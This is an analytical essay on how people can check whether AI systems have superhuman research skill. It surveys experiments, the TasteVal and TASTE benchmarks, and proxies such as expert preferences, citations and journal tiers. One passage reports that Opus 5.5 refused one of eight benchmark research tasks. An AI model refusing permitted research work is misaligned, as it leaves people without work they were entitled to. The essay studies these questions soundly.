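Specialists agree that models have improved enormously, but they still disagree about which kinds of research were responsible for the field's progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) attribute most of the progress in pretraining to better data, but they call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered much less. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of the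 assumptions behind them were changed.

### Scoring the researcher instead of the decision

A developer may be able to find out who makes good decisions without knowing which decisions were good. In the simple model where every decision raises or lowers the result by the same amount, one AI researcher might get 60 percent of decisions right and another 50 percent. If each makes fifty decisions and trains a model, the better researcher's model will win about 84 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Eight such projects from each researcher would be enough to detect the difference at the usual statistical standards. Luck in the outcomes or a smaller gap in skill would raise that number. If the better researcher got only 55 percent right, each would need just over thirty projects.

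A developer could give an AI system and a leading human team the same starting model and computing budget, then compare the models they produce. This comparison is the best answer to the problem of dividing credit, and it could also support a claim of superhuman ability. As with a chess engine, observers would not have to understand why the winner's decisions were better.

The comparison requires many complete projects from the same starting point, and a company normally runs its largest project only once. Projects with small models are cheap enough to repeat, but Gundlach and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the researcher who wins with small models would also win with large ones.

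## The view that most hard-to-check skills are only slow or costly to check

On a third view, most skills that people call unverifiable can be checked, but doing so would take more money or time than anyone has spent, or a finer grade than pass or fail. For example, a company with enough money could run its largest project dozens of times to learn whether an AI system or a human team makes better research decisions at full scale.

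### Paying for harder tests

An essay from Epoch AI applies this view to benchmarks. Classic benchmarks used only text, were easy to grade, had short tasks, and covered subjects in which experts did better than AI systems. Models have now mastered many of them. The essay suggests relaxing one of these four features, and says the only drawback is that the new benchmarks take more time and money to make.

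GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, shows what extra effort in making a test can achieve. A speaker in a discussion published by Epoch AI recalls that experts tried one another's questions, which confirmed, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions very hard. GPQA stayed useful for about two years, even though models that reason at length before answering arrived during that time.

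GPQA kept all four features. The money went into better questions, and experts could still supply the answers. A test of superhuman long-range strategy would have to give up three of the features: easy grading, short tasks and experts who outperform the AI system. A test can work if it gives up only the last. Nobody had an answer key for the Riemann hypothesis, but Lean could still check the proof that Alpöge and Claude found in 2026. If a test also gives up easy grading, experts can't supply the right answer and software can't check a proposed one.

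*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, also treats the ease and cost of checking as separate conditions. (SWE stands for software engineering.) It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take people years or decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are both easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. If the third view is right, AI systems should also become able to do tasks that are easy but expensive to check, once someone pays for the checks.

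### One experiment, 12 models

Many people judge models' research skills by using them every day. They ask for a research idea, find that it isn't good enough, and have the same experience with the next model. An experiment published in August 2026 shows how they could miss steady improvement. It gave 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at the same research task.

The task was to reproduce a 2018 experiment by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, which tested whether debate between AI systems could help a weaker judge reach the truth. The judge is a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels until the judge has six, and the judge then picks a winner. The debaters choose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which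 explores many possible continuations of the game to find a promising move.

The author listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met. GPT-3 soon strayed from the task. GPT-3.5 could define a digit classifier, but its attempts didn't train it on a few pixels, had the debaters play at random, or made other conceptual mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as placeholders. One of o1's three attempts was the first to include a real debate game. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

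The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, so progress was measurable about three years before GPT-5. A grader who checked only whether the whole reproduction was correct would have failed almost every attempt before GPT-5, and the ability would have seemed to appear suddenly.

A simple calculation shows why the two grades differ so much. If a model meets each of the 14 requirements with probability *q*, independently of the others, it meets 14*q* of them on average but meets all of them with probability *q*¹⁴. When *q* is 50 percent, the model meets seven on average and succeeds once in about 16,000 attempts. At 80 percent, it meets about 11 but still succeeds only 4 percent of the time. Raising *q* from there to 99 percent adds fewer than three requirements to the average but increases the success rate to 87 percent. Real requirements are not independent, since a program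 without a debate game fails several at once, but the same effect occurs whenever success requires getting many things right.

The author also concludes that the task would have looked unverifiable in 2023. Reinforcement learning works only if some attempts are better than others. Models before GPT-4o wrote programs so far from correct that a check would have found little difference between them. Once models wrote partly working programs, those programs could be ranked by the same 14 requirements. By analogy, research ideas may seem impossible to grade today partly because models' ideas are still too poor for a test to rank.

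These two conclusions partly conflict. If the requirements showed progress from GPT-3.5 onwards, they must have distinguished between the early attempts to some extent. Both conclusions could hold if the models differed but each model's attempts were about equally bad, but three attempts per model are too few to show that. The experiment also covers only one task, and later models' training data may have included more about the 2018 work. The analogy with research ideas is the weakest step, because a new idea has no correct version to compare it with, as a reproduction does.

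### Waiting for the result

A commenter on an essay about misalignment in current AI systems argues that much of the work that seems hard to check is only hard to check at first. A reader may be unable to tell today whether a strategy memo is good, but six months later some of its predictions will have come true or failed, and the decisions that followed will have shown whether its reasoning was sound. AI companies already get some delayed feedback when users ask follow-up questions or complain weeks later. They could collect more by having the AI system offer to check back in six weeks to ask what worked, and they could use the answers for training.

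The commenter distinguishes tasks where some fact will eventually show whether the work was right from tasks where none will within a reasonable time. The first group includes forecasts, strategy memos and code that people use. The second includes judging whether an alignment research agenda is good, or whether a claim about a model's inner workings is conceptually sound. Experts may disagree about these as much after two years as they did at the start. The commenter doubts that commercial pressure will produce good feedback on the hardest tasks, but hopes that AI systems can learn to flag their uncertainty so that people know where to spend more time.

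Strategy memos fit the first group only partly. A memo's prediction that a competitor will cut prices by June can be checked in June. But a company that follows a memo's advice to stay out of a price war never learns how the war would have gone, and its later profits are weak evidence of whether that one decision was good. Training on the predictions alone could also reward a model for filling its memos with safe predictions. Slow forecasts are a better example for the commenter's argument, since the eventual answer covers everything the forecaster claimed.

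### What money and time can fix

One writer says that dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify is like dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, because the second group contains very different things. A reader of the piece expects AI to automate hard-to-verify tasks much sooner if they are merely expensive to check. The table sorts the difficulties in checking by whether money or time would remove them.

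| Why checking is hard | Example | Would more money help? | Would more time help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is expensive | Repeating a company's largest training run | Yes | No |
| The result comes late | A forecast about 2036 | Rarely | Yes |
| The grade is too coarse | Pass or fail on a long program | Yes, if experts can write finer requirements | No |
| The result is noisy | A company's profits after it takes advice | Yes, if someone can repeat the decision | Only if similar decisions keep coming up |
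| There is no counterfactual | A research direction that nobody followed | Yes, if it pays for another team to follow it | No |
| The check finds only flaws | A review that finds nothing missing from a paper | Partly: more reviewers find more flaws | Partly: some flaws appear in use |
| The test is dangerous | Giving real power to a system that may be misaligned | No | No |
| Judges share the same error | Physicists' belief in the aether in 1880 | Only if it pays for new evidence | Only if new evidence appears |
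| The goal is unclear or disputed | The quality of a novel | No | Rarely |

Even a formal proof can fail to show that an answer is right if the goal is unclear. Suppose an AI system gives a shopper a proof that a particular fridge is the best one for the shopper's long-term values. A computer could check every step, but the shopper may not understand those values well enough to notice a wrong assumption about them.

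Tasks grouped together as unverifiable can be hard to check for different reasons. In an interview quoted in Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, Amodei gives three examples: planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR, and writing a novel. A Mars plan is mainly expensive and slow to check, because someone has to fly the mission to see whether the spacecraft arrives. A safe arrival would still not show that the plan was better than a human team's. A laboratory can check fairly quickly whether CRISPR, a gene-editing method, cuts DNA in the right place. It was much harder to know beforehand that the research would lead to such a method. Biologists noticed the unusual bacterial DNA behind it in 1987, and the editing method followed only in 2012. Paying for more readers' opinions of a novel would not make the readers agree.

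Karpathy sees two other ways for a model to acquire a skill that people could not check even with more money or time. The model can generalise from tasks that people can check, or it can imitate people, which he considers a weaker method. Imitation seems unlikely to take a model far beyond the people it imitates, so superhuman skill would probably have to come from generalisation.

Dangerous tests are the clearest case in which more time does not help, and Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". A commenter on the note compares governments and the heads of AI companies to the US Army officers who had to trust physicists' calculations that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The officers could not check the calculations, and testing them directly meant detonating a bomb. The commenter considers dividing such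 a problem so that a leading mathematician approves the mathematics and engineers approve the design, but would not "bet the world on it".

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason for this caution when they warn that even correct pieces of research can add up to an overconfident conclusion if someone combines them badly. Extra money can pay for a better check of each piece, but someone still has to judge how the pieces fit together.

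### When nobody knows the right answer

The 14 requirements could be written because the original researchers had already designed the experiment. The list can therefore rank attempts only up to a faithful reproduction. A model that improved on the original would score no more than 14, and might score less if its improvement broke one of the requirements.

Wei gives an example of an incomplete answer key. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it easier to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on the list. Such omissions matter more for superhuman work, because the best answers may be the ones that no expert thought to include.

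Experts may also leave out criteria. Someone who knows nothing about hacking can see whether a hack works, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could understand the code or modify it later. The best human researchers could be in the same position when they assess a superhuman research plan. A developer could pay them to write a longer list, but it would still contain only the criteria they know about. An AI system might suggest others, and people would then have to judge whether those were good.

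The third view is much stronger for skills that have an outcome, even if it comes late or is expensive to check. As with the chess engine, people can see that an AI system's forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters over hundreds of questions without knowing how the system made its forecasts.

People can also test whether a system detects a difference they cannot see themselves. Suppose two balls look identical to a colour-blind person, and a friend says one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A friend who was guessing would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

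Someone could show an AI system two research plans that experts consider equally good, many times and in random order, and ask which is better. If the system kept choosing the same plan, that would show it could tell them apart. But it might be responding to length or style, and someone would have to carry out both plans to find out whether it was responding to quality.

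## Designing experiments: research taste with results in days

Carrying out rival research plans for small machine learning problems takes only days. This makes it practical to test at least part of research taste by scoring the researcher instead of each decision.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) divides research taste into strategic taste, which is skill at choosing a problem, and tactical taste, which is skill at choosing how to work on it. This section covers tactical taste, which consists of designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) calls this experimental taste and measures it by the results that researchers achieve. By contrast, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores models' judgments of AI safety proposals by how well they match experienced researchers' preferences, so a model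 with better judgment than those researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

### Forty hours on one chip

TasteVal consists of eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can learn the solutions in training, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

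They did publish a similar task that they left out of the benchmark. The researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion, drawn from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small language model on the chosen text. The score is how well the model predicts good-quality text, averaged equally over the nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so if each language got an equal share of the training text, the model would train on all of the Zulu more than four times. The researcher must decide whether that much repetition helps, how to filter out spam and cookie notices, and which of these questions is worth an experiment.

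An attempt at a task works like this:

1. The Researcher, which is the model or human expert under test, reads the task and describes an experiment in words. The Researcher may not write or run experiment code.
2. An automatic monitor reads the description. It rejects any that would leave research decisions to the programmer.
3. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiment on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI computing. It reports the results without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next.
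4. The Researcher sees how the result scored on a validation set, and designs the next experiment. This continues until the chip has been busy for 40 hours or 120 hours have passed in total.
5. The Researcher picks a final submission. Its score comes from a separate test set, and the Researcher never sees any test scores during the attempt.

Because every model works with the same Coder, differences in scores should reflect the choice of experiments, not programming skill. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it played both roles itself, which suggests that hiding the code from models does not hold them back much.

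Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before starting, and none was allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its human baseline. The study tested 20 AI models released between 2023 and 2026, most of which made six attempts at every task.

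### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste by how much computing it saves. The compute multiplier is

compute the expert needs to reach a score ÷ compute the model needs to reach the same score.

Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so the multiplier compares how long the expert and the model each took to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 hours and the model reached that score in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model finishes with the lower score after 40 hours and the expert reached it in 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07x, which means the expert baseline needed about three hours to match its final score.

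A multiplier of 2x means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip. It does not mean that half as many chips would be enough, because a longer run lets a researcher learn from each result before designing the next experiment, while extra chips only allow more experiments at once.

The overall figure for a model is the geometric mean of its multipliers on each task, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average out to 1x. This can hide large differences between tasks. In TasteVal the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude from task to task, so most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks.

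Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30x and a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but limiting the comparison to the other seven hardly changes the result. No other model in the standard setup had an interval entirely above 1x. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the chip, compared with $9,123 for one by a human expert.

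The comparison is demanding in that it sets a model's average attempt against the best human attempt. But with 24 experts across eight tasks, each task had only three experts on average, and the best of three randomly chosen experts will, on average, outrank only about 75 percent of the experts in the field. Opus 5.5 is also the highest scorer of 20 models, so luck may account for some of its lead. The result is good evidence that a model can surpass strong researchers at these tasks, but weaker evidence that it can surpass the best ones.

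The human experts may also have been at a disadvantage because they were new to working through the Coder. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their proposals per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions left out details. The experts' rejection rate was 69 percent lower in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten. The disadvantage was probably small, because rejections did not use any of the 40 hours and no expert reached the 120-hour limit.

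### Two trends from the same attempts

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14.0 months before that. The change came with the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the faster trend remains in a range of other analyses of the data.

The final scores show no such acceleration. To compare them across tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn assigned 0 to a naive baseline, a weak submission that takes no taste to produce, and 1 to the expert's final score. On this scale, which ignores how quickly a model reached its score, performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95 percent confidence interval 8.4 to 29.8 months).

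| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o3 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Each of the last three steps in the table roughly triples the multiplier, but the final score rises by 63 percent, then 44 percent, then 13 percent. The likely reason is that a researcher working on a fixed problem finds the easy improvements in the first few hours, and later ones take much longer. A model that moves from a poor score to a mediocre one has therefore matched only a few hours of the expert's work, whereas a small gain near the expert's final score can match half of the expert's allotted time.

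Suppose that, near the expert's level, every doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the score. A researcher with a multiplier of *m* would then finish with a score of

1 + 0.1 × log₂ *m*.

A researcher with twice the expert's efficiency gets a final score of 1.1, only 10 percent better than the expert's. To score twice as high as the expert, a researcher would need 1,024 times the expert's efficiency, or ten doublings.

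The faster doubling doesn't necessarily mean that models began to improve more quickly in December 2025. Steadily rising scores would produce the same faster doubling once models reached the range where the experts had made slow progress. The multiplier shows how much computing time a developer could save, which is why people who forecast AI progress want it. The final score shows how much better the finished product would be on the same budget.

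Newer models make better use of long attempts. 21 percent of attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5 improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 often found one workable solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting that solution's settings.

### Beyond the expert's best score

A direct comparison with the expert can't measure how far a model has gone past human level, because the multiplier of a model that beats the expert depends only on when it reached the expert's final score. If two models both reach that score after 20 hours, and one then stops improving while the other goes on to triple it, both have a multiplier of 2x.

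Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing the newest models with Opus 5.0, an earlier Anthropic model, and converting the result into a comparison with the human expert. If a new model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.25 times as efficient as the expert, the new model would be rated 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times as efficient as the expert. They estimate the conversion from models close enough to both Opus 5.0 and the expert for a meaningful comparison.

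The conversion assumes that the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the expert is the same at every score. Nobody can check this above the expert's final score, so the 2.30x for Opus 5.5 is partly an extrapolation. Comparing future models with a newer AI reference would raise the ceiling again, but would add another conversion between those models and any human.

The final scores have no such ceiling, and they also put Opus 5.5 ahead of the expert baseline, at 1.14 (95 percent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31). But a score of 1.14 only means that Opus 5.5 improved on the naive baseline by 14 percent more than the expert did. It doesn't show how hard the extra improvement was to find. An expert might have found it with another day of work, or might never have found it. Longer human attempts would help settle this, though Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear sign that the experts would overtake the models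 if everyone had more chip time.

### Hiding the score

The tasks are easy to verify by design. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and the validation set closely resembles the test set. Researchers at an AI company rarely have such a good measure of progress. They often have to build their own, and it may be a bad one.

To see how much the models depended on the score, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, the validation set and the validation scores. The Researcher knew only that its final submission would be scored somehow. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. Both roughly halved, although neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks.

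The human experts attempted only the normal versions. They would probably have done worse without the score too, so 0.54x is a lower bound on how Opus 5.0 would compare with experts under equal conditions. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can beat experts when neither can see the score.

Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data and tested on that, but the results often predicted the real score poorly. Skill at building a proxy can therefore be measured too, as long as someone else knows the true score. At the frontier of research, there may be no true score.

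The final score is also an imperfect measure of how well a researcher interprets results. The best human experts began by repeating a run to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). Without repeats, a researcher can easily mistake chance for a real improvement. If ten variants of a method are equally good, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than average.

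A researcher who believes such a result has drawn a false conclusion, but their TasteVal score may suffer little. If the lucky run produced a model that also does well on the test set, the submission keeps its high score even though the method behind it is no better than the others. The mistake lowers the score only if it leads to worse experiments afterwards. In a real laboratory, colleagues might adopt the method and devote far more resources to it.

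### Taste or metric optimisation

Some people will object that TasteVal measures how well models improve a metric, which is a long way from research taste. The benchmark's own data on novelty give this objection some support. Fable 5.0, working with web access, sorted 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes:

- Tuned: the submission follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
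- Composed: it puts together several published components in a new combination.
- Modified: it changes the structure of at least one published component.
- Invented: at least one structural component does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was labelled Invented. Jaffe and Sherburn then had about 1,600 more experiments from the most successful attempts labelled, including experiments that had failed, and found no inventions among them either. An AI system assigned the labels, so this part of the study depends on its judgment of what counts as new.

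Jaffe and Sherburn largely accept the criticism. They attribute progress on the benchmark mainly to shallow and moderate optimisation, such as tuning settings and adapting known methods, and warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. They also point out that the benchmark doesn't test the ability to choose problems, since every task supplies one.

But the human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20 percent were Tuned, 72 percent Composed and 8 percent Modified. Experienced researchers were therefore also using whatever skill the tasks require. Hiding the score reduced the multipliers of a newer and an older model by similar proportions. This suggests that models have not become better only at following an explicit metric, because the newer one should then have lost most of its advantage. The evidence is weak, since it comes from two models and four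 tasks.

The compute limit also makes it hard to do well by brute force. Every wasted training run uses up some of the 40 hours, so a researcher has to choose which ideas to try and when to give up on them. Most submissions below a multiplier of 0.5x are Tuned and most above it are Composed, which suggests that the better attempts involved more than adjusting settings. Choosing well among known methods is part of research taste.

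A benchmark can't show whether AI systems are more inventive than people if neither group invents anything, so inventiveness remains untested. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to improve results. Success at this scale also may not carry over to large models, given what Gundlach and colleagues found.

### Predicting the result

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the tasks. A model read each experiment's description, along with the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores, and predicted the experiment's validation score.

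Jaffe and Sherburn measured each error relative to how much the scores had been changing. If the score had changed by 0.04 on average between one experiment and the next, a prediction off by 0.02 counted as an error of 0.5. Always predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated this unavoidable error to be at least 0.21.

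The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures, which puts their average error near 0.41. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 percent of it by about October 2030. This progress is slow compared with the growth of the compute multiplier, so models have evidently become much more efficient researchers while still predicting results only moderately well.

More thinking between experiments may help. In one variant of the benchmark, Opus 5.0 could not sit idle during an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for cancelling the run. It was 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53 percent more. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement may be due to chance.

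Prediction avoids the problem of dividing credit, because each experiment tests one forecast, whereas a final score combines the effects of dozens of decisions. Prediction would suit a test of superhuman judgment well, but Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models only with simple rules such as repeating the last score. To compare the models with people, someone would have to ask human experts to predict the same results.

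## Choosing research directions whose worth shows over years

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every researcher in TasteVal a problem and could score the result within days. Research organisations first have to choose the problem, and it may take years to find out whether they chose well. Testing or training this skill today requires a label that is available sooner. Researchers have tried experts' preferences, the papers that people went on to publish, citations, journals' decisions and benchmark results. All of these can help separate sensible directions from poor ones, but they would also label some of a superhuman AI's best choices as mistakes.

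### What experts prefer

The AI safety benchmark TASTE relies on experts' preferences. To build it, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

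Before the discussions, researchers choosing between two proposals agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for choices in which researchers were strongly confident after the discussions. The benchmark consists of 92 confident choices in which the two scores also differed by at least two points. Estimated human agreement on these is 77 percent. Among the AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 percent.

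If the 92 pairs were independent, the standard error of Fable 5's score would be

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 70 percent. The true uncertainty is larger, because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs. The best model may therefore be little better than chance, and the ranking of the others means almost nothing. The researchers' lead of 17 points is more solid, at about two and a half times its own standard error.

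Even a precise score would be hard to interpret. Suppose the labels picked the better proposal 77 percent of the time. A perfect judge would disagree with the labels the other 23 percent of the time and so score 77 percent, the same as a typical researcher. A model that scored 95 percent would look far better, but it could pick the better proposal at most 82 percent of the time, because it would have reproduced most of the researchers' mistakes.

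The 77 percent measures agreement, and nobody knows how accurate the labels are. If two researchers are each right with probability *a* and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which equals 0.77 when *a* is about 0.87. But if they share a false belief about which techniques work, they could agree just as often and usually be wrong.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23 percent of disagreements, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21 percent, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of making progress, which an experiment couldn't settle as it could a question about a technique. Another 17 percent arose because someone had misread the proposal.

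The scoring scale also stops at human level. The top score, 5, means a proposal is comparable to one from a full-time safety researcher, so the raters could not record that a proposal was better.

The models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to, so some of their shortfall may have little to do with taste. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' scores by 17 points.

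### What researchers did next

A research community's later choices are stronger evidence than its opinions, because researchers have to spend their own time on them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers published between January and August 2026, using how closely those papers resemble one another as the human level. The models reached about 26 percent of that level in the literature they cited and 18 percent in the ideas they proposed. Their proposals came closest to the papers on which problem to study and why, but rarely took the same approach.

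A brilliant direction that nobody else will think of until 2035 counts as a miss, just like a useless one. To address this, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 71 for expected success. Proposals that overlapped with a 2026 paper averaged 54, and those that overlapped with none averaged 47. They conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

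That is reasonable evidence about these six models, but it would not help much in judging a superhuman one. The reviewers were guessing whether an idea would succeed, and an idea far ahead of its field may look likely to fail. The papers also had an advantage, because researchers could test their ideas and drop the ones that failed before publishing. The blinding was not very effective either. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 86 percent of reviews of the proposals, against 39 percent for the papers.

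In the study, models that matched more human ideas also did not always receive higher ratings. Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, yet reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution.

Vague ideas are a further problem because a forecast that researchers will "improve reasoning in language models" is almost certain to match some later paper. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked models for up to five ideas at a time across 52 topics and checked them against later papers. Qwen2.5, a small open-weight model, scored above OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader, and the researchers could not determine how much of its lead came from that.

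### Citations and journals

Citations at least show that other researchers took notice. An early test of strategic taste took 38 papers from early 2024 about training language models to reason, and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared short descriptions of the papers, and all three predicted the ranking badly. Even when Gemini could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking correlated with the real one at only 0.525. No human researchers attempted the task, so the test can't show whether the models did worse than people.

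With much more data and a broader range of papers, models do far better. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year in which one paper had many more citations than the other. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs picked the more cited paper in 82.7 percent of test pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent without this training. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, so it had not simply memorised which papers became popular.

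Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact *I* as the number of citations it can expect over all future years:

*I* = E[*c*₁] + E[*c*₂] + E[*c*₃] + …,

where *c*ₜ is the number of new citations in year *t* and E stands for the expected value. Nobody can observe that sum, so in practice they use the citations a paper has so far. The 2025 papers had had less than two years to collect any. One example in the study compares two papers that came out a week apart in July 2025.

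Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to teach a second model to propose ideas. For each starting paper, the model wrote several ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. These ideas had no citations, so the reward depended only on the judge's predictions of which ones people would cite. As training continues, the ideas that earn high rewards may drift away from good research.

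Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, measure the worth of research ideas by journals' decisions instead of citations, which they say depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They reduced published articles to a research question and its theoretical framing, then asked AI models and human experts which of four tiers of journal had published each. In management research, a small model trained on 4,479 earlier examples was right 59.2 percent of the time. Majority votes among 48 journal editors and editorial board members were right 41.6 percent of the time, and leading AI models without this training averaged 31.1 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent.

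This result is superhuman only in a narrow sense, since the trained model is better than editors at predicting where an article appeared. Gong and colleagues call the journal's tier a proxy for quality. If leading journals reject a certain type of good work, the model learns to rate such work poorly, which raises its score. The data also contain only published articles, so a direction that no journal would accept never appears.

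### How long recognition can take

Some important papers attract little attention for decades, and people who study citations call them "sleeping beauties". Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists mostly overlooked them until 1900. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen described the correlations between particles that physicists now call entanglement. Their paper received few citations for decades, until entanglement became central to quantum computing and cryptography.

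A judge that used 15 months of citations would have marked both papers as failures, and one that used 30 years would still have marked Mendel's as a failure. Waiting longer also doesn't reveal how common such cases are, because historians only know about the overlooked papers that somebody eventually noticed.

Ai2's *PreScience* (2026) tests how well models predict the citations that AI papers receive in their first year. The most highly cited papers were consistently the hardest to predict. A forecaster can do well on average with ordinary papers and still miss the few that change a field.

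### Which idea wins on a benchmark

Of these labels, only benchmark results do not depend on what other researchers think of an idea. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing methods from AI papers had won on more benchmarks. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, was right on 77 percent of 1,585 test pairs, while models without this training were close to chance. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas barely affected its predictions.

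The system competed with 25 specialists on 45 of these pairs, which were about language models. It got 29 right (64.4 percent), while majority votes of five specialists got 22 right (48.9 percent). With so few pairs, the difference could easily be luck. The best specialists on each topic, chosen with hindsight, got 27 right. The result is a good reason to doubt that experts can make such predictions reliably, but it does not yet show convincingly that the system makes them better.

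*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the approach with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A trained model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. But the main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, so it only partly tests forecasting. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) uses the harder task of predicting the score itself instead of the winner.

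Wen, Si and colleagues' system fell from 77 percent accuracy to 48 percent when they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering. Mule and colleagues' system lost about 6 points when it did the same, and Gong and colleagues also found that reasoning did not help. The most accurate predictors in these studies therefore give a verdict without an argument that anyone could examine. People would have to trust such a system on its record, and no system yet has a record on research directions that take ten years.

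| Label | Trained on earlier labels? | Best model | Human experts | Guessing |
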